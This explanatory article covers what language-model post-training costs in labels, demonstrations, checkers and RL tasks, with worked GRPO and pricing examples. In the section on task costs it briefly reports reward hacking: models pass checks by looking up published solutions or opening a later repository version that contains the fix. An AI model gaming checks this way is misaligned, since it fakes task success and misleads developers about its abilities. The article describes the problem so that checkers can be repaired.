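# The cost of labelled data in language-model post-training, and how to reduce it

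## What each post-training method needs from annotators

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of raw text. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it receives. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions usually come in batches. The second stage, post-training, is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into one that answers the question.

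Training on raw text needs no annotators, because the correct next word is already in the text. Post-training needs either good responses for the model to copy or some way of marking the responses it produces. Traditionally, these came from annotators, people hired to write or judge responses, and what they supply is called labels. Labels cost more for hard tasks than for easy ones, because few people can provide them.

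### One problem in four forms

A small arithmetic problem is enough to show what the methods need. It comes from *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), where it served to screen online workers. Weng babysits for $12 an hour, and yesterday she babysat for 50 minutes. What did she earn? A developer might hold this problem in any of four forms:

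- The bare question. Somebody wrote it, but nobody has to solve it.
- The question with a gold answer, meaning a final answer that the developer trusts as correct: 10.
- The question with a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer: "An hour is 60 minutes, so Weng earns 12 ÷ 60 = $0.20 a minute. Fifty minutes at $0.20 comes to $10." A prompt paired with a good response for the model to imitate is a demonstration.
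- The question with a checker, a program or model that decides whether an output is correct. Here a few lines of code could find the final number in a response and compare it with 10.

Writing the checker takes more care than it seems to. The screening rule for the online workers accepted any response containing "10" or "ten", which is fine when a person is skimming survey replies. A program applying the same rule would also accept "$100" and any wrong answer containing the word "often". Developers therefore tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and check only what is there.

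### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, define its objective as the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which can be written

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,d)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(d_i\mid q,d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is the demonstrated response (the trace followed by the answer), and $D$ is the collection of $|D|$ such pairs. The response consists of the tokens $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to each of them. Training gives the model the question and the demonstration so far, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the next token the annotator wrote. For example, if the model has the babysitting trace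 as far as "comes to $" and gives the token "10" a probability of 0.3, that token adds log 0.3, about −1.20, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution rises to about −0.11.

Nothing in this objective refers to correctness. Had the annotator slipped and written $12, the same procedure would have raised the probability of 12 just as readily. All the quality control has to happen beforehand, in the annotator's head and in whatever review the developer pays for. The compensation is that every token carries a training signal, so SFT is quick and stable. In one of Verma's runs, on a few hundred worked solutions, the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly went from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. (That figure measures prediction with the demonstration in view, so it does not show that the model can solve a problem alone.)

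Distillation uses the SFT objective, but a stronger model, the teacher, replaces annotators in writing the demonstrations. The student model trains on the teacher's responses or traces. Gold answers are optional but useful, because they let the developer sample several responses per question and discard the wrong ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this filter to the output of an intermediate version of DeepSeek-AI's own reasoning model and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples.

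### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without demonstrations. The model attempts the problem itself, a checker marks the attempt, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. One sampled attempt is a rollout, and the share of a model's rollouts on a problem that are correct is its pass rate. For one question, the objective that Wang and colleagues give is the expected reward, which can be written

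$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)=\sum_{s}P_\theta(s\mid q)\,R(s,a)$$

The sum runs over every response $s$ that the model could write to question $q$. The reward $R(s,a)$ is one when the final answer in $s$ agrees with the gold answer $a$, and zero otherwise. The expression is therefore the model's expected pass rate on the question, which RLVR tries to raise across all the questions in the training set. It no longer includes the demonstration $d$, because the model writes its own trace as part of $s$ and that trace is not compared with a worked solution. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) writes that penalty as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

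To raise the pass rate, the training algorithm has to know which rollouts to favour and by how much. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a result to expect on each question. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

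$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is the group's average reward and $\delta$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable.

If two of eight rollouts on the babysitting problem end in 10, the correct answer, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *OR Else* (2026), so every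 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group of rollouts equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average push towards the correct rollouts and the average push towards the wrong ones. The proof covers only the first step after sampling and leaves out the penalty term. A lone correct rollout gets a large advantage, but the group as a whole moves the model most when half its rollouts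 are correct.

Anyone paying for gold answers gets no training update from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. If the pass rate is $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous in this way with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is about 10% at a pass rate of one in four and about 66% at one in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a public collection of 215,608 maths problems, each with an answer that somebody had worked out. The collection lists how often the small open model Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 tries. At eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the groups would produce no update.

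RLVR also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. This is a toy task, and the two models differ in size as well as starting rate. But the researchers also changed the starting rate directly, and found that models learned the quotation quickly after fine-tuning on it and failed after fine-tuning against it. Verma reports a practical case in which the task was beyond the model's ability and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The usual remedy is a short round of SFT first, which requires demonstrations.

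Under outcome-only GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A rollout that calculates Weng's pay with the invalid step 12 − 2 = 10 gets the same +1.73 as one that calculates it correctly. RLVR saves the cost of having a person write or read the trace, but this means nobody has checked the reasoning.

### Who supplies what

The move from written demonstrations to automatic checkers took only a few years. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering model with a web browser, OpenAI hired contractors, usually with a degree, who spent about 15 minutes on each demonstration. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that they wrote responses to some 13,000 prompts. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by RLVR directly from a base model, with no demonstrations, and the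 model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. RLVR is now a routine stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose it because a program could check the answers to every prompt they had.

| | SFT on human demonstrations | Distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Annotators, users or public collections | The same sources | The same sources, but only questions the model sometimes gets right are useful |
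| Reasoning traces | Annotators write them | The teacher writes them | The model writes its own; developers often add a small starting set |
| Gold answers | Part of each demonstration | Optional, for discarding wrong traces | Required wherever the checker compares answers; exam setters, textbook authors or annotators supply them |
| Checker | None | Optional, for the same filtering | Required: a matching program, or tests and a machine to run them on |
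| Teacher access | None | Required, directly or through published traces | None |

According to the table, a developer could avoid hiring annotators altogether. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete post-training pipeline at Amazon that comes close, with no new human annotation and no teacher of its own. Its SFT stage used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, but several of those datasets consist of responses from other organisations' models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Kimi-K2. Chang and colleagues disclose these as "upstream generation dependencies".

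DeepSeek-R1 also relied on human annotators. DeepSeek-AI trained it on about 26,000 maths questions with reference answers. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then had a language model rewrite more traces the same way, and annotators checked the results. The paper's credits name two people who co-led data labelling for the whole project. Even R1-Zero relied indirectly on annotators' work, since DeepSeek found that the web pages in its pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

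Checkers also depend on human work. A checker for maths problems needs an answer key, which the people who set the exam worked out. For programming problems, DeepSeek collected 7,655 tasks from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their test cases. It had a model write candidate tests, used correct submissions to remove the invalid ones, and then kept the tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. The submissions served as labels, although their writers were not hired annotators.

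Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the standard pipeline as critically dependent on expensive human-written traces, since R1-Zero used none and Amazon commissioned none. Both needed work that other people had already done and made available. This saves money because a published answer key or set of traces can be used for any number of models, but only where that earlier work exists. An insurer that wants a model to apply its own unpublished claims rules will find no answer key online and no teacher model that has seen the rules.

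In such cases the developer has to pay for labels, and harder problems cost more. Most adults can answer the babysitting problem in under a minute. A competition problem or a fault in a large program needs a specialist, who takes longer to write a full trace than to give only the answer.

Beyond some level of difficulty, spending more on annotation does not make the labels reliable. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. When experts cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, the gold answer is only a best guess, and SFT and RLVR will both train the model towards it even if it is wrong.

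## What labels, traces and RL tasks cost

The price of supervision depends mostly on who or what produces it. A language model can answer the babysitting problem for less than a cent, while a working copy of an office chat application, in which a model can practise clerical work, may cost a developer $300,000. Few buyers or sellers publish their prices, so most figures come from job advertisements, press reports and interviews with people in the trade, and many are rough.

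### From a fraction of a cent to $300,000

Machine-written labels are the cheapest. Grok 4 cost $15 per million output tokens in August 2025, according to Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). At that rate, a 200-token answer costs 0.3 cents and a 20,000-token reasoning trace costs 30 cents, not counting the charge for reading the question. Comparing two long responses costs more because the model has to read both. The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* estimates that machine labels cost about an eleventh as much as human ones, which would be about six cents per comparison given its human price of $0.67.

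The same post gives $0.20 to $0.50 for a simple human annotation on a platform such as Scale AI. The post's $0.67 figure comes from a 2024 estimate, and project management costs extra. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, puts a careful comparison at several dollars. About a dollar is therefore a fair round figure for a crowd label, but it is too low for work that needs a trained reader.

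In 2025, Zhu and Kang assumed that a hard question with an expert's answer costs $100 (*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*). They give no source for the figure.

RL tasks are the most expensive items. An RL task is a prompt with its checker, often set inside an environment, which is software the model can act on, such as a code repository or an imitation shopping site. In early 2026 Barber and Denain collected prices for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at companies that build these tasks or train models on them. Several agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Two founders separately said that exclusive use costs four to five times as much, which may explain part of the spread.

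The environment a task runs in is a separate cost. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, the office chat application, at around $300,000. But one replica can hold hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the website replica adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and the Slack replica adds $1,000.

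| Item | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer written by a model | About 0.3 cents | Calculated from the Grok 4 price in Erdil and colleagues, August 2025 |
| Reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens written by a model | About $0.30 | The same |
| Simple crowd annotation | $0.20–$0.50 | *The Economics of Alignment*, undated |
| Crowd comparison of two responses | $0.67 | The same, from a 2024 estimate |
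| Careful comparison by a trained rater | Several dollars | AfterQuery, undated |
| Expert-written item | $100, assumed | Zhu and Kang, 2025 |
| RL task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| Website replica | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| Replica of a complex product | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |

### Wages and the vendor's share

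For data that costs more than crowd labels, most of the price is expert time. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, also found platforms recruiting specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more.

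Typical offers are lower. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), a page on AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects advertisements from many platforms, gives a median of $60 an hour for coding work on 5 December 2026, with most offers between $35 and $140. The board's rate survey, *The AI Training Rate Card*, gives a median of $90 for maths and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median offer was $300 at one platform, Surge AI, and $24 at another, Volga Partners. That category combines several professions, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn. Still, the twelvefold gap means that a buyer cannot infer an expert's quality from the job title.

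The buyer also pays the vendor that recruits and manages the experts. The largest body of recent evidence concerns Mercor, which supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a July 2026 report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. An hour that earns the expert $60 therefore costs the customer about $90. Mercor's headline revenue includes the contractors' pay, a point that Dina (2026) raises in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

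*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an August New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If those payments are two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, its revenue is about $2.2 billion a year, close to the annualised $2 billion that The Information reported for June.

Mercor told investors to expect annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. In November its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Demand has spread beyond written answers. OOAK, a Paris startup that sells real company records for training agents, said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

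Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The article also reports that Mercor had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks to post-train an open Qwen model, whose success rate on 480 separate test tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a set of that size would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

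### What the price of one task pays for

An expert who writes a question and its answer has done less than half the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about the people who do these jobs, describes a former journalist whom a recruiter offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. She joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each item took several hours and then went to other workers for review.

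RL tasks usually involve further costs. A second expert may do a blind solve, attempting the task without seeing the first expert's solution, because a task that only its writer can solve may be impossible as written. Reviewers reject some drafts, and others are so easy or so hard for the model that training on them has no effect. Somebody also has to repair the checker, because models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the work (reward hacking). Barber and Denain's interviewees gave two examples from programming: looking up a published solution, and opening a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. One founder said that closing such gaps takes "many many iterations".

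A buyer can put these steps into one formula for the cost $C$ of a usable task:

$$C=\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{w\,(h_w+h_b+h_r)}{y}+w\,h_f\right)+\frac{E}{N}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, and $h_w$, $h_b$ and $h_r$ are the hours of writing, blind solving and review per draft. The yield $y$ is the share of drafts that are kept, so dividing by it spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the kept ones. Each kept draft then needs $h_f$ hours of repair. The share $s$ is the fraction of the buyer's payment that reaches the experts, and $E/N$ is the environment's price divided by its number of usable tasks.

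As an example, suppose a programming task pays the median coding wage of $60 an hour, with two-thirds of the price going to the experts, as at Mercor. The hours and the yield are invented, but consistent with the "several hours" per item in the Chinese feature. The environment is an existing code repository, which costs little to set up, so the last term is zero.

| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
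| Writing the task, solution and checker | 4 | $240 |
| Blind solve by a second expert | 2 | $120 |
| Review | 1 | $60 |
| Rejected drafts, at a yield of 60% | 4.67 | $280 |
| Repairing the checker | 3 | $180 |
| Vendor's share | – | $440 |
| **Price of one usable task** | **14.67** | **$1,320** |

The resulting price falls within the range that Barber and Denain heard, and writing accounts for only $240 of it. If the yield drops from 60% to 30%, the price rises to $2,370. Hiring a lawyer at $300 an hour would raise it to $6,600.

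The order of the checks also affects the price. If a program could catch every bad draft as soon as it was written, for example by running the writer's own solution through the checker, the second expert and the reviewer would see only good drafts. The price would then fall to $1,140.

Automatic rejection also makes very low yields affordable. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that turns public code changes into tasks. It starts with 450,000 proposed changes and keeps one only if, among other conditions, some tests fail before the change and pass after it, and the tests that already passed still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks, a yield of 4.7%. If experts had spent seven hours on every draft, as in the example above, each task kept would have cost nearly $9,000 in wages before any repairs.

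### Whether labels cost more than compute

Zhu and Kang argue that human data now costs more than the computing power used in training. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of the major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the publicly reported compute costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

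The two totals do not cover the same work. A vendor's revenue comes from all its customers and projects, including experiments and models that were never released to the public. Zhu and Kang count only the marginal compute of the final training runs, leaving out the cost of building data centres and all earlier research. But revenue also excludes labelling by a developer's own staff, which lowers the labelling total and so works against their conclusion. Kourabi and Patel report that xAI, for example, has hired its own tutors since it launched.

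The revenue estimates are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Zhu and Kang's growth figures look even less reliable. They say that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, drove most of the increase. But if the 2024 total was, say, $2 billion, 88-fold growth would mean the whole industry took in only $23 million in 2023. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny startup as much weight as Scale AI.

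Two case studies use the assumed price of $100 per item. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of training compute. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 annotations and $360 of compute. The annotations would have cost $60,000, 167 times as much as the compute.

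Zhu and Kang price labels at $100 per item and correctly point out that labels would still cost more than compute if that price were ten times too high. But the actual cost depends heavily on where the items came from. Labels for MiniMax-M1 cost more than its compute only if the average item cost more than $3.57, and for SkyRL-SQL the threshold is $0.60. An expert could not write a hard problem for $3.57, but a developer can download one with its answer from a public collection for free, or buy a short machine-written answer for less than a cent. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that their $100 applies to items that a human labelled. They do not show that MiniMax paid humans to label 140,000 items, so their 28-fold ratio compares compute with the estimated cost of replacing the data, not with what MiniMax spent on it.

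Barber and Denain reach the opposite conclusion about frontier developers, which they expect to spend far more on compute than on RL environments. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, and compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. They expect the conclusion to hold for Anthropic too, although it is smaller than OpenAI. Even the annualised $2.8 billion that Mercor forecast from all its customers for the end of 2026 is only 15% of OpenAI's projected research and development compute spending.

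The estimates disagree mainly because they use different denominators. Zhu and Kang divide by the cost of the final training run, while Barber and Denain divide by the cost of all research compute, including failed runs and small experiments. Barber and Denain also count only environments, whereas Zhu and Kang count all labelling. If a developer spends $31 million on labels, $10 million on the final run and $500 million on research compute in total, its labels cost 3.1 times as much as the final run and about 6% as much as the research compute.

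The useful comparison depends on the buyer. A company that adapts an open model with a published recipe runs few experiments, so it spends little on compute beyond the final training run, and labels can easily be its main expense. A laboratory inventing new training methods will spend far more on compute.

### When a cheap task wastes compute

Erdil and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells RL tasks, argue that saving money on tasks may be a mistake if compute costs more than the tasks do. By their account, an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens in mid-2025, and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, a 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50. Training samples 64 attempts per task, so the compute for one task costs $480 per run. A developer reuses the task in about five runs, which brings its lifetime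 compute cost to $2,400.

They write that spending $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute is like "putting cheap tires on a Ferrari". They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. In early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, interviewees still put the price of most tasks at $2,000 or less.

Tasks that cost more can be the better buy if fewer of them are defective. Suppose that 40% of $100 tasks are defective and teach the model nothing, compared with 5% of $1,000 tasks, and that each task uses $2,400 of compute. The cost per sound task is then ($100 + $2,400) ÷ 0.6, or about $4,170, for the $100 tasks and ($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.95, or about $3,580, for the $1,000 tasks.

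This conclusion depends on the compute figure, however, and $2,400 is probably high for most tasks. Erdil and colleagues use the public price of Grok 4 because a developer could have sold the same capacity to customers. But that price includes a profit margin, and a developer loses no sales by using capacity that would otherwise stand idle. Many tasks also need much shorter attempts. If the developer's own cost is a third of the public price and an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, lifetime compute falls to $160 per task. A sound cheap task then costs about $430 and a sound expensive one about $1,220. At these defect rates, the expensive tasks are worth buying only when lifetime compute exceeds about $1,440 per task.

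Mechanize has an obvious interest in persuading developers to pay more. Bad tasks do waste compute, but that doesn't show that more expensive tasks are better. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and a largely automatic process can produce such tasks. The wasted compute is, however, a reason to spend money on inspection. If one task in five is defective and each task uses $2,400 of compute, a check that reliably finds the bad ones saves up to $480 of compute per task checked. The check may be worth more than that, since a wrong answer key can also teach the model something false.

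### Why quality control limits growth

Hiring is fast. After the former journalist's first project ended without warning, Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more.

Inspection is harder to expand because it needs the same scarce experts as writing. In the worked example, every four hours of writing require three hours of solving and reviewing by someone else with similar expertise. Doubling the number of writers without adding inspectors would only lengthen the queue for inspection. Someone must also supervise the process, and a researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain said that such people are not easy to find.

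Contractors working by the hour on an unnamed client's project also have little reason to care whether the model improves, and can ask a chatbot to write the item. The developer then pays $90 an hour for text that a model could have produced for a few cents, and may not notice because the text reads well. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about this.

Flaws in checkers and environments are even harder to find by reading. A checker can look sound until a model finds a way to cheat it, so the builder has to run a model against it, study the attempts that passed, fix the fault and run the model again. Environments need similar testing. One researcher complained that many builders use AI tools to quickly build buggy imitations of websites that are useless for training.

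Established vendors charge partly for their system for catching such faults. Large buyers also take on some of the management. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and, to limit the overhead, requires its vendors in most domains to use specified sandbox frameworks, software that runs each task in isolation. Demand still exceeds the supply of tasks that pass inspection. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the quality its customers require.

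## How many demonstrations and checked problems to buy

A thousand good demonstrations can change how a model answers, but extending what it can do usually takes many more. For RLVR, the number of problems is a poor guide to how much the model will learn, because problems it always or never solves add nothing to training, whatever their price.

### Diminishing returns on demonstrations

The first few hundred demonstrations usually help far more than the next few hundred. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite earlier work in which the gains from SFT followed a power law. A common way to write such a law gives the error rate after training on $n$ demonstrations as

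$$E(n)=a\,n^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Every doubling of $n$ multiplies the error rate by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. Suppose that factor is 0.9. A model that fails 20% of the time after 250 demonstrations will fail 18% of the time after 500 and 16.2% after 1,000. Halving that last figure would take about 6.6 more doublings, or roughly 96,000 demonstrations in all. At $100 each, the first thousand cost $100,000 and the rest cost $9.5 million.

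These numbers are invented, but a buyer can find the real ones with a pilot batch. Training separate copies of the model on 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations shows how fast errors fall, and therefore how much the next thousand is likely to reduce them.

Small sets teach format and style well because every demonstration repeats the same lesson. All of 1,000 responses can show their steps and end with the answer in a box, but a particular fact may appear in only one of them, or in none. If the insurer with unpublished claims rules has 400 of them, and each demonstration applies one rule at random, 1,000 demonstrations give an average of 2.5 examples per rule and leave about 33 rules with none. On claims that depend on those 33 rules, the model will follow the house style but give wrong answers.

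The best-known case for small sets is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a public collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

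Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from raw text, and that post-training teaches it which format to use. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis", and their other experiments fit it. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%, although 30 conversations contain very little knowledge. With a smaller model, filtering the demonstrations for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many demonstrations made no difference.

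But LIMA's test prompts were mostly requests for advice, explanations and stories, and graders picked the response they preferred. A model can do well on such a test by writing clearly, without getting better at hard problems. Raghavendra and colleagues included tasks that a program can score, such as school mathematics, and found that SFT kept improving the models as the number of examples grew to 20,000. LIMA's plateau therefore seems to apply to style rather than to skill at hard problems.

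### Demonstrations or preference labels

Part of the budget can go to preference labels, in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Raghavendra and colleagues used them mainly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the following loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

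Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, starting from their odds under $P_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $P_{\text{ref}}$.

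To find the best way to divide a budget, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters in more than 1,000 runs. The runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and grade-school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%.

Below about 1,000 examples, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best mixtures contained a growing share of preference labels. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. At $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label, the smaller set would cost about $3,800 and the larger one about $18,400.

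Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a maths question with a bare number or phrase. DPO could reward one response over another, but it also kept the model close to its original behaviour of answering without steps. Spending a tenth of the budget or slightly less on demonstrations fixed this "cold start" problem. With 1,000 worked solutions out of 10,000 examples, the model learned to reason step by step, and DPO could then improve that reasoning. Scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose by 15 to 20%.

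The best split between demonstrations and preference labels also depends on their relative prices. Generating the data with GPT-4o cost the researchers $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2:1. They estimate that the ratio for human annotators is between 2:1 and 1:1. When they varied the ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than preference labels.

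The result applies most directly to a company adapting a small open model to one familiar task. The study included no model above 10 billion parameters and no RLVR, and GPT-4o judged the outputs for two of the four tasks. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

### Choosing what the experts label

A buyer can also save money by sending experts only the items from which the model is likely to learn most. This is active learning. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google used it to train models that detect ads breaking its policies, such as clickbait:

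1. A language model with a written description of clickbait labels a large pool of ads.
2. A program groups similar ads together, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign, and finds where the groups overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. The model has probably got one of each pair wrong.
4. Experts label those pairs, so they spend no time on obvious cases.
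5. Some of the expert labels go into fine-tuning the model and the rest into testing it. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when nearly all ads are benign. Two raters who each call 95% of ads benign at random will agree 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

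The experiment compared about 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred expert ones. The expert set had about 400 training ads and 250 test ads for the easier of two tasks, and about 250 and 150 for the harder one.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
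| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
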